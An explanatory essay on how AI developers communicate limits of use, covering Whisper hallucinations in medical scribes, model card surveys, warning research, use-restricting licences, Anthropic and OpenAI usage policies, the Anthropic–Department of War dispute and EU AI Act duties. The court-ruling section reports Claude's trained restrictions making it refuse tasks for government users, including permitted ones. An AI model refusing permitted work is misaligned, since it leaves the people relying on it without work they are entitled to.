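These rates depend heavily on the clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the same large-v3 model produced text for only 40% of recordings without speech. Neither figure measures how often a consultation will contain invented text, since people talk through most of it. But a developer could name audio without speech as a risk in a model card, and a vendor could then use software to cut silent stretches before transcription. The vendor would have to check that the software doesn't also remove quiet speech, such as a patient's mumbled "no".

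*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) tested several versions of Whisper, including large-v3 and the faster turbo, and still describes it as writing sentences for audio that contains no speech. It adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so a defect can spread to products that don't contain Whisper. OpenAI also used 4 million hours of audio transcribed by large-v2 to train large-v3.

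AI scribes, tools that write medical notes, are now common in England too. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported in August that the patients' organisation Healthwatch England found such errors. Twenty-seven of these tools were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. The report doesn't link the errors to Whisper, and a wrong drug name may be an ordinary mishearing. But a scribe that isn't regulated as a device doesn't need an official statement of its intended purpose, so clinics depend on whatever limits the vendor chooses to state.

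### How a warning gets lost

OpenAI's warning has to pass through several organisations before it can help a doctor, and can weaken at each step. Software companies often get a model from a catalogue rather than from its developer. Microsoft advises in its catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains", although OpenAI had recommended against such use. A product manager who reads only the catalogue could decide that a review by the doctor counts as caution, and go ahead.

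The vendor may then change the model, as Nabla did with 7,000 hours of extra training. OpenAI's card probably no longer describes Nabla's product. But the vendor should then replace the old warning with a new one that includes its own test results. If it only drops the old warning, the product has no statement of limits, although its makers know more about its weaknesses than anyone.

A hospital that buys a note-taking service may not know which speech model it uses. Anyone there who does find the model card will be reading a document that OpenAI wrote mainly for AI researchers. The hospital's purchasing committee is more likely to see a word error rate in a sales presentation, and that figure would not reveal the problem.

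The doctor sees only the finished note. Many of these tools summarise the transcript, which could make an invented passage harder to recognise. In one transcript, Whisper made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The name looks strange in the middle of a conversation, but a summary might change it to "patient took antibiotics", which looks ordinary.

No one in this chain has to act in bad faith for the warning to disappear. As with the sepsis alert, the simplest remedy is the hospital's contract, which could require the vendor to name the underlying model, pass on its warnings, and explain with test results why any of them no longer apply. The vendor could also put a short notice above each draft note:

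> This software sometimes adds statements that nobody made, especially around pauses. In a 2023 test of the speech model it is based on, this happened in about one in 70 ten-second clips. Before you sign, check every drug, dose, allergy and diagnosis. You can replay the recording for seven days.

### How well other cards state limits

Whisper's card was better than most. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a card, although these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to find out which sections the developers had filled in:

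| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers wrote most about information they already had. Writing a training section takes little more than copying the settings, but a useful limitations section requires tests that the developer may never have run. Even the evaluation sections usually gave results only for the whole test set, not for subgroups. Of the sections on use, 8.1% described uses to avoid.

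*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap. In July 2022, 60% of the 55,280 models on the site had no card. The researchers compared a random sample of 378 cards with the template from Mitchell and colleagues. About half had a heading for intended use, though many of these headings had nothing under them. Only 0.3% had a section on caveats and recommendations, far below the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found, probably because Liang and colleagues counted limitations sections that didn't follow the template's headings.

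The cards that did exclude uses often used broad terms. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, studied 265 model documents that discussed ethics, which were probably more careful than average. Of the out-of-scope uses they found, about 53% were critical tasks, such as decisions about employment or safety. Another 31% were situations such as using the model in a product without first assessing the risks. OpenAI's advice on high-risk domains fits this pattern. Such exclusions are reasonable, but developers could write most of them without testing the model.

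These surveys describe Hugging Face in 2022 and 2023. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* later found that 993 of the site's 1,000 most popular models had a card. The site had more than 944,000 models by then, and popular models had usually had cards before, so this is little evidence about the rest. Only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words, excluding code.

### What a developer gains from writing a card

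Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team added the cards in two batches a week apart, then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after with those of 92 similar models.

Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 47%. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the three weeks after each batch included Thanksgiving, for the comparison models too. Together, the results are weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

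Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a statement of limits works. If a hospital reads a clear warning on the model's card and decides not to use an unsuitable model, the warning has worked, but the model has one fewer download. A developer who wants as many users as possible therefore has little motive to describe the model's weaknesses well.

Better tools can help developers who are willing to document their models but busy. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in a model card while they develop a model (*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, 2023). In a study with 16 participants, those who had the tool thought more carefully about ethics and the context in which people would use the model.

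A language model can now write an entire model card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested this on 48 models, giving the language model each model's files and any research paper about it. About 54% of the cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had an error in only one section. Research papers were by far the most useful input. The sections on caveats and recommendations were among the least similar to human-written ones.

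This is unsurprising, since a language model can copy the number of training hours from a paper but can't report a weakness that nobody has tested for. It can easily write that a speech model "may perform less well in noisy conditions", which would be true of almost any speech model. Such generic text is not new. Gao and colleagues found the same sentence about research on bias in 21 documents.

Automation works better when the software measures something. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, only 2% of the cards had a section on environmental impact, but tools that tracked emissions during training generated 85% of those sections. A tool for speech models could run each new version on 1,000 silent clips and record on the card the share that produced text. A developer who lets a language model draft the limitations section should at least delete every sentence not supported by a test result,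 or mark the condition it describes as untested.

### Whether readers act on stated weaknesses

A precise warning is useful only if people rely on the system less where it is weak and keep using it where it is strong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Their 225 participants had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some received an AI system's answers along with short descriptions of how well it did on particular kinds of input. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the system's mistakes and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate.

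Suppose a fifth of cases are difficult, and an AI system gets 90% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the difficult ones right. A person working alone gets 75% of both kinds right.

| What the person does | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 80% |
| Reads a specific warning and decides the difficult cases alone | 87% |
| Reads a vague warning and overrides the system on a random quarter of cases | 79% |

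The specific warning raises accuracy because the person can recognise the difficult cases and does better on them than the system. If the person were right on only 30% of the difficult cases, deciding them without the system would reduce overall accuracy to 78%. The vague warning makes the person more cautious but slightly less accurate.

Newer trials with language models have had similar results. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people to solve logic problems or estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers tried three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer and highlighting that showed where the model was uncertain. These made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally did not make them better at judging when to follow the model's advice.

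The wording and placement of a warning also matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and were correct more often. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

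These were online studies with short tasks, and most doctors are busier and know more about their work than the participants did. A clinician who sees the same notice at the top of 20 notes a day may stop reading it within a week. Still, the trials suggest that a warning works best when it appears beside the output and concerns that particular case. Medical scribe software could highlight any sentence it produced from a stretch of audio with little speech, so that the doctor checks two lines instead of the whole note.

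The doctor who held the consultation is also well placed to act on such a warning, because she was there. A specialist who reads the note a month later has no memory of the consultation to check it against, and the recording and the highlighting may be gone by then. A warning that only the doctor sees therefore has to lead her to correct any error before she signs the note.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

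A developer can also try to make its limits binding through the licence, but OpenAI did not do this with Whisper. Hugging Face lists large-v3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use for any purpose but requires people who redistribute the model to keep certain notices. A hospital would therefore not breach the licence by ignoring the advice on high-risk domains.

Some other developers use "responsible AI" licences, which list forbidden uses. The licence for the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. It also requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on the next user. If Whisper had come with such a licence, Nabla would have had to put the restrictions in its contracts with hospitals, and the warning would have been more likely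 to reach them.

These terms are hard to enforce. A downloaded model runs on private computers, so its developer usually learns about a forbidden use only from a news report or a former employee. The developer then has to decide whether to sue a company that may be promoting its model. A patient harmed by a forbidden use is not a party to the licence and generally can't enforce it.

The legal basis is also uncertain. In 2008 a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. That case was about program code written by people. A trained model consists mostly of numbers calculated by a computer, and it is unclear whether copyright protects them. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who got a copy from a third party could argue that they never agreed.

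Vague terms make enforcement harder still. About 14% of the documents that Gao and colleagues studied mentioned a licence, law or policy governing use. One told users to follow the relevant laws "in their jurisdictions" without naming any. A court could more easily enforce a clause such as "you may not put transcripts from this model into a patient's record unless a clinician has checked them against the recording", because it requires a specific check.

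Even a clear clause banning medical use has drawbacks. It would also stop a careful vendor that had tested its version on thousands of visits, unless the developer granted an exception. And developers who restrict fields of use can't call their licence open source under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, though many companies look for open-source licences when they choose software. The developer of a model as popular as Whisper could probably manage without some of those users, but a small developer might decide that a warning in the model card is enough.

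## General-purpose models and their usage policies

A general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT will attempt almost any task a user can describe in words. One customer uses it to translate recipes and another to find errors in a contract, and neither use is more "intended" than the other. The maker of a plant app can describe the app's intended use in a sentence and treat everything else as out of scope. A list of intended uses for a general-purpose model would need thousands of entries and still omit much of what customers do.

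Developers therefore reverse the default used for the sample shuttle, which may operate only in conditions that its table permits. A usage policy, the rules that customers accept when they use a hosted model, permits every use it doesn't forbid and attaches conditions to some risky ones. This keeps the policy short, but customers learn little from it about untested uses. A vet who wants help interpreting alpaca blood tests can find out that the use is allowed, but not whether anyone has tested the model for it.

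### Anthropic's policy of November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its Claude models, whether through its own app, a cloud provider or another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

The policy begins with prohibitions for all users, under 15 headings. Many concern acts that are illegal almost everywhere, such as fraud, spreading malware and sexually exploiting children. Others are stricter than most countries' laws. For example, users may not have Claude design a weapon, write erotica or suggest whom the police should arrest. Some prohibitions depend on permission, so a security researcher may use Claude to look for weaknesses in a network if its owner has authorised the work.

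For uses that could seriously affect a person's health, rights or livelihood, Anthropic sets conditions instead. It lists 11 fields. Three of them mainly concern advice to a person: legal, medical and financial. The other eight concern decisions about a person: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and disputes, which include immigration. Anyone who uses Claude to produce a recommendation in these fields has two duties:

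- A qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or carries it out. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge it, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change it.
- The user must clearly tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation.

Anthropic had aimed its 2025 requirements at consumer-facing uses. The new ones also cover an employer that ranks job applicants with an internal tool.

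Different duties apply when equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, such as a delivery robot in a hospital corridor or a pump that adjusts a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or a separate controller, so that they hold even when the model makes a mistake that no one notices.

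The exemptions matter as much as the list of fields. A company may use Claude without a reviewer to give general information, explain a diagnosis that a doctor has already made, or draft and summarise internal documents. A medical scribe built on Claude could qualify for the exemption for internal documents, because it summarises a consultation and recommends no treatment. OpenAI's warning against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" may likewise not have covered a scribe built on Whisper.

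Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for loans. The lender in the credit example could have Claude draft a recommendation from a carpenter's accounts, but an underwriter would have to review it even if Claude recommended approval. That seems right, since a loan the carpenter can't repay would harm him too.

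The rules for agents, which carry out tasks through browsers and other tools, are much shorter. Whoever builds or deploys an agent is responsible for ensuring its actions comply with the rest of the policy, and an agent that communicates with outsiders must disclose that it is an AI. The policy has no equivalent of the US bank regulator's entries on which data an agent may access and which actions it could take, so each deployer has to write its own.

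Anthropic can enforce much of its usage policy because, unlike OpenAI with Whisper, it doesn't offer Claude for download. It monitors use, blocks some outputs as the model produces them, and can limit or close accounts. Approved security and life-science researchers can get looser safeguards. The requirement that a qualified person review outputs is much harder to enforce. Anthropic might recognise a prompt about a rental application, but it can't see whether the letting agent read the answer carefully or only clicked "approve".

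### Professional advice from ChatGPT and downloadable models

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy from October 2025, address the same subject in one clause, which forbids "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". The law firm Baker Donelson compares the clause to the rules Anthropic announced that August, since both companies emphasise human oversight.

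The word "appropriate" is vague, and it is unclear who counts as giving the advice. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether she can withhold rent because her boiler is broken. If a housing charity puts her question to ChatGPT and passes on the answer, the clause clearly requires a lawyer's involvement. If she asks ChatGPT herself, she gets tailored advice without a lawyer. After OpenAI updated its policy on 29 October 2025, FindLaw reported that the models would continue to provide what users asked for. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for developers to shift liability to users.

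Anthropic's policy seems to have the same gap. Its requirements apply to users who "provide" a recommendation. A clinic that runs a chatbot on Claude therefore needs a clinician to review each diagnosis, but apparently no review is required when a patient, who is less able than a clinician to spot a mistake, types her symptoms into Claude's own app.

Developers of downloadable models can write similar rules, but they can't monitor compliance. Meta made its acceptable use policy part of the licence for Llama 3.1, a family of models it released in 2024. The policy forbids the unlicensed practice of law or medicine. It also forbids military use, although Meta made an exception in November 2024 for US national security agencies and their contractors.

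Meta also requires developers to tell the people who use their AI systems about any known dangers. A rule like this could have helped OpenAI's warning about Whisper reach doctors. By contrast, OpenAI's usage policy for its downloadable gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, requires little more than obeying the law.

### Limits based on harm and limits based on reliability

Most of these rules concern harm, and only some concern reliability. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether a more accurate model would make the use more acceptable. More accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would be more dangerous, so that ban is about harm. A model that interpreted blood tests more accurately would weaken the case for having a doctor check every result, so that requirement is largely about reliability.

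Some requirements in usage policies do more than guard against the model's errors. A human reviewer catches mistakes, but is also someone a rejected job applicant can hold responsible. Requiring people to disclose their use of AI would make sense even if the model never made a mistake.

Anthropic's policy contains no error rates. The same two duties apply in all 11 fields, although Claude may be much better at explaining a tax form than at interpreting a rash. The policy's most general remark on reliability is that the company's products "may not be suitable for all use cases". The remark does not include the conditions that make a use unsuitable, any drop in performance, supporting evidence or an alternative.

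Developers usually put such details in a system card, a long report on a model's tests and risks that they publish with the model. An older example is OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models, from April 2025. In a test of factual questions about people, o3 made things up 33% of the time, compared with 16% for an earlier model, o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and wrote that understanding why would take more research.

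That passage has three of the four elements. It gives a condition (questions about people), a figure with another model's beside it, and the test that produced both. It doesn't tell the reader what to do instead. A short notice for deployers could have added that:

> This model often invents facts about people. In our test, it did so on 33% of questions, about twice as often as our earlier model o1. Users should check every name, date and job title against a reliable source before publishing it.

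Even this version would not help a clinic estimate how often the model gets a drug dose wrong. A system card can't cover every use, but it could list the fields where the developer has measured errors and mark the others as untested. The card for a model released in late 2026 should also warn about inconsistent answers to easy questions. Kelly and colleagues found that these were most common when the question involved an image.

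### The decline of medical disclaimers

Few people read a system card before asking a medical question, so a warning is more likely to reach them in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that such warnings had almost disappeared. They asked 17 language models 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, repeating each question three times, and counted the answers that included an explicit disclaimer, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

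| Year of the models | Models tested | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline was less steady than it looks. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while the unweighted average for the other eight models was about 1.3%. Most developers' models had therefore nearly stopped giving disclaimers by 2024.

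The researchers also submitted 1,500 medical images with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, and a simple average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%. Disclaimers in answers about images therefore probably declined less than reported.

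The researchers did not count a sentence as a disclaimer if it only recommended seeing a doctor, because it didn't mention the model's own limits. An answer that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance could therefore count as having no disclaimer, although this is the most useful advice it could give.

Sharma and colleagues argue that developers should include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to how serious the case is. A fluent answer can sound as if a doctor had approved it, and someone who trusts it too much might delay treatment. They found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so the two could be related only through the models' age, and the correlation doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because accuracy had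 improved.

Better accuracy is part of the case for dropping medical disclaimers. If a model gets 5% of medication questions wrong and adds a disclaimer to every answer, 19 out of 20 disclaimers will appear beside a correct answer. Users who see the same disclaimer every time learn to skip it, or may ignore good advice. The old disclaimers were also badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be fatal.

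Developers also have commercial reasons not to repeat disclaimers in every answer. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. A company that invites people to discuss their test results is unlikely to want each answer to begin by saying that the chatbot is unqualified. OpenAI stated that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a user sees that statement once, if at all, and may have forgotten it when she asks about a lump six months later.

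The case against a general disclaimer is stronger than the case against warnings. A standard sentence about not being a doctor gives no condition under which the answer might be wrong. For a question about a common painkiller, a better warning would be:

> This dose is for adults with healthy kidneys. If you have kidney disease or take blood thinners, ask a pharmacist before you take any.

The user can check whether either condition applies to her, and she knows what to do if it does. The trials in the previous section also suggest that warnings work better when they concern the particular answer, but the model then has to identify which of its answers need one. Until developers can show that it does so reliably, a general disclaimer has some value for drug doses and emergencies.

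### Two uses that Anthropic refused to allow

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, banned Claude from its systems because of a dispute over two uses that Anthropic prohibited, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one and permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

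| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two. |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". |
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused. |
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. |
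| 4 March | The department formally notified Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk". |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in two courts. |

The label is meant for suppliers that might let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. No American company had received it before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two threats contradictory.

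In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, mainly because of their unreliability. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on improving them, but it had not accepted.

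He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because of the harm it could do. The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would increase the harm. In emails to the department, Anthropic had also raised the reliability problem that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

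### How strong the reliability argument is

In his passage on weapons, Amodei makes clear that the exclusion applies only when no human takes part in selecting and engaging targets. He supports partially autonomous weapons and offers them as an alternative. But he gives no error rate or test results. He had sent the department a detailed explanation on 15 January, which he said came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". There may be good reasons to keep a weapon's test results secret, but without them outsiders can't judge how far Claude falls short.

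Even a low error rate could be unacceptable. Suppose a drone's software classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, and 20 of the 10,000 vehicles it scans belong to the enemy. It would target about 20 enemy vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so about five in six of its targets would be civilian. If a person checked each target and rejected 95% of the wrong ones, five civilian vehicles would remain, which is still far too many.

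The department could reply that soldiers also misidentify targets, so the software should be compared with the people it would replace. It could also argue that it is better equipped to test weapons than a software company because it has firing ranges and combat records. Both points are reasonable, but they support joint testing at least as well as they support removing the exclusion now. Under joint testing, the exclusion would end once the software reached an agreed error rate.

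Joint testing would not have settled who makes the final decision. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. There is a democratic argument for his position, because elected officials answer to voters for how the country fights and Anthropic's managers do not. A military that needed each supplier's approval for each kind of operation would also be hard to run. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies.

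The reply is that a company can accept this and still decline to sell its product for a particular use. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Relying on the law alone also works poorly where the law is out of date, as Amodei argued it was for purchased data. The two sides exchanged draft contract language, but according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the department's last version had "made virtually no progress" on either use.

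### What the courts decided

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views, and had denied it a fair hearing before acting. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

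On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The two courts also differed on how Anthropic's limits work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the exclusions in the department's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". By the court's account, Anthropic could not enforce them technically, could see little of how the department used Claude, and had no access to the model once the department installed it, so it could not switch Claude off in the middle of an operation.

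The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The majority also pointed to a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. In his February statement, Amodei had denied that Anthropic ever objected to particular operations.

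Both descriptions could be accurate, since Anthropic may be unable to interfere with an installed model that may still refuse a request because of its training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". An unexpected refusal can be dangerous even if the limit behind it is sensible, much as a driverless car that stops in its lane can block an ambulance.

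A developer could reduce this risk by documenting what the model does when it receives an excluded request, as well as which requests are excluded. For a model that analyses intelligence, the entry might read:

> The contract forbids using this model to select and attack targets without a human decision. We cannot detect or block this use from outside your network. The model's training may cause it to refuse some requests, including permitted ones. You should test it on the planned tasks before each operation and have another way to complete them.

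Such an entry would probably not have prevented the dispute, which was about who decides. But it would have let commanders plan for refusals and given the courts a clearer record of what Anthropic could and could not control.

### The position in December 2026

The department's exclusion of Claude remains in force. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Military contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. As of April, they could use it in other work, MeriTalk reported, and Judge Lin's August ruling also struck down Hegseth's broader ban on doing business with Anthropic.

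Both cases continue. The government's appeal in the California case was still before the Ninth Circuit in October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, while that request was pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

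## Limits of use as a legal duty in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a developer's description of what its system is for largely determines which duties apply, what the developer has to test and how customers may use the system. The Act calls the developer the "provider", a legal status that a customer can acquire by changing a system enough.

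The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. Others have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so a European bank that used the salaried-only credit model would be using a high-risk system. Because the list is based on purpose rather than technology, a program that sorts documents is generally high-risk when it filters job applications but not when it sorts invoices.

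### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which includes sales materials and statements as evidence of that use, along with the instructions and technical documentation. If a vendor's manual restricts a credit model to scoring employees, but its sales presentation shows the model scoring a self-employed carpenter, both documents are evidence of the intended purpose.

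Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably expected human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a loan officer might type a self-employed carpenter's profit into the salary field because the form has no other place for it.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and to reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. Warnings are meant for the risks that remain. For example, if a model is not intended for self-employed applicants, and a single question about source of income would screen most of them out, a provider that relied only on a warning in the manual would have trouble defending its choice.

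### What the instructions must contain

*Article 13*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, lists everything that instructions for use must contain. The sample entries below are for a credit model that a vendor sells to banks.

| Required content | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | The vendor's name and address |
| Intended purpose | Estimates the risk that an applicant with a wage or salary will default on a personal loan |
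| Expected accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | Predicted 4.0% defaults among salaried borrowers, and 4.1% defaulted; less accurate if unemployment rises sharply |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | If staff enter business profit as salary, people may get loans they can't repay |
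| Where applicable, how the system can help explain its output | Lists the inputs that most affected each score |
| When appropriate, performance for particular groups within the intended use | Separate figures for part-time workers and for people in a new job |
| When appropriate, specifications for input data and relevant facts about the training and test data | Income from payslips only; all data come from approved applicants |
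| Where applicable, how to interpret the output | Of 100 applicants with a score of 5%, about five should default |
| Changes planned at the first assessment | Yearly retraining on the same kind of data |
| Human oversight measures | An underwriter can overrule any score |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Compare predictions with outcomes every three months |
| Where relevant, how to keep and read the logs | Export the log each month |

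The list covers most of the four elements of a usable warning. A provider must state the conditions that affect accuracy, an accuracy figure, and the metric used. Providers are less certain to include advice on what to do instead, although it would fit naturally in the entry on human oversight.

The Act lacks the separate field for out-of-scope uses that the US rule for hospital software had. This leaves a gap, because the provider has to report performance only for groups "on which the system is intended to be used". Once the vendor excludes the self-employed, it no longer has to report under that item that 9% of them defaulted when the model had predicted 5%. The figure might belong under foreseeable misuse, but only if the error threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan that ruins a borrower arguably meets that condition, but the bank's own loss does not. A good vendor would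 include the figure anyway, because it is the best argument for obeying the restriction.

The circumstances that affect accuracy may lie outside the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from another vendor, uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system, the second system may become less accurate even though it hasn't changed. The second vendor can't predict every update, but it could state in its instructions that hospitals should retest the alarms whenever the source of the risk estimate changes.

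Article 13 also requires the information to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Being concise conflicts with being complete, which is another reason to put only the limits that would cause the most harm if ignored on the first page.

### The technical file

The provider must also keep a technical file, whose contents Annex IV lists. It is mainly for the authorities, and a customer has no general right to see it. The parts most relevant to limits are:

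- the provider's main design choices and assumptions, including about the people on whom customers will use the system
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected them
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the system's limitations, with its accuracy for particular groups within the intended purpose
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, including discrimination

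The file must state accuracy for particular groups, while the instructions must do so only "when appropriate". An authority can therefore compare the two documents. If the file shows that the credit model performs badly for people in their first months of a job and the instructions don't mention them, it is hard to call the instructions complete.

A July 2026 regulation lets small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies provide the file in a simplified form. The file's usefulness for checking limits will depend on whether the Commission's simplified form still has room for separate results.

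### What binds the bank

Suppose a bank in Lisbon buys the credit model. Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the model according to the instructions. The eligibility check described earlier would be one such measure. To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data suit the intended purpose, so it may not enter a carpenter's profit in the salary field.

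This duty makes precise wording matter more, because "may be less accurate for some applicants" gives the bank nothing to comply with.

Article 26 imposes other duties that could expose misuse. The bank must assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, and must tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in a summary of deployers' duties. Under Article 27, a bank that uses AI for credit scoring must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts, and record which groups of people the system is likely to affect. If the bank planned to score the self-employed, that record should list them, which would conflict with instructions that exclude them.

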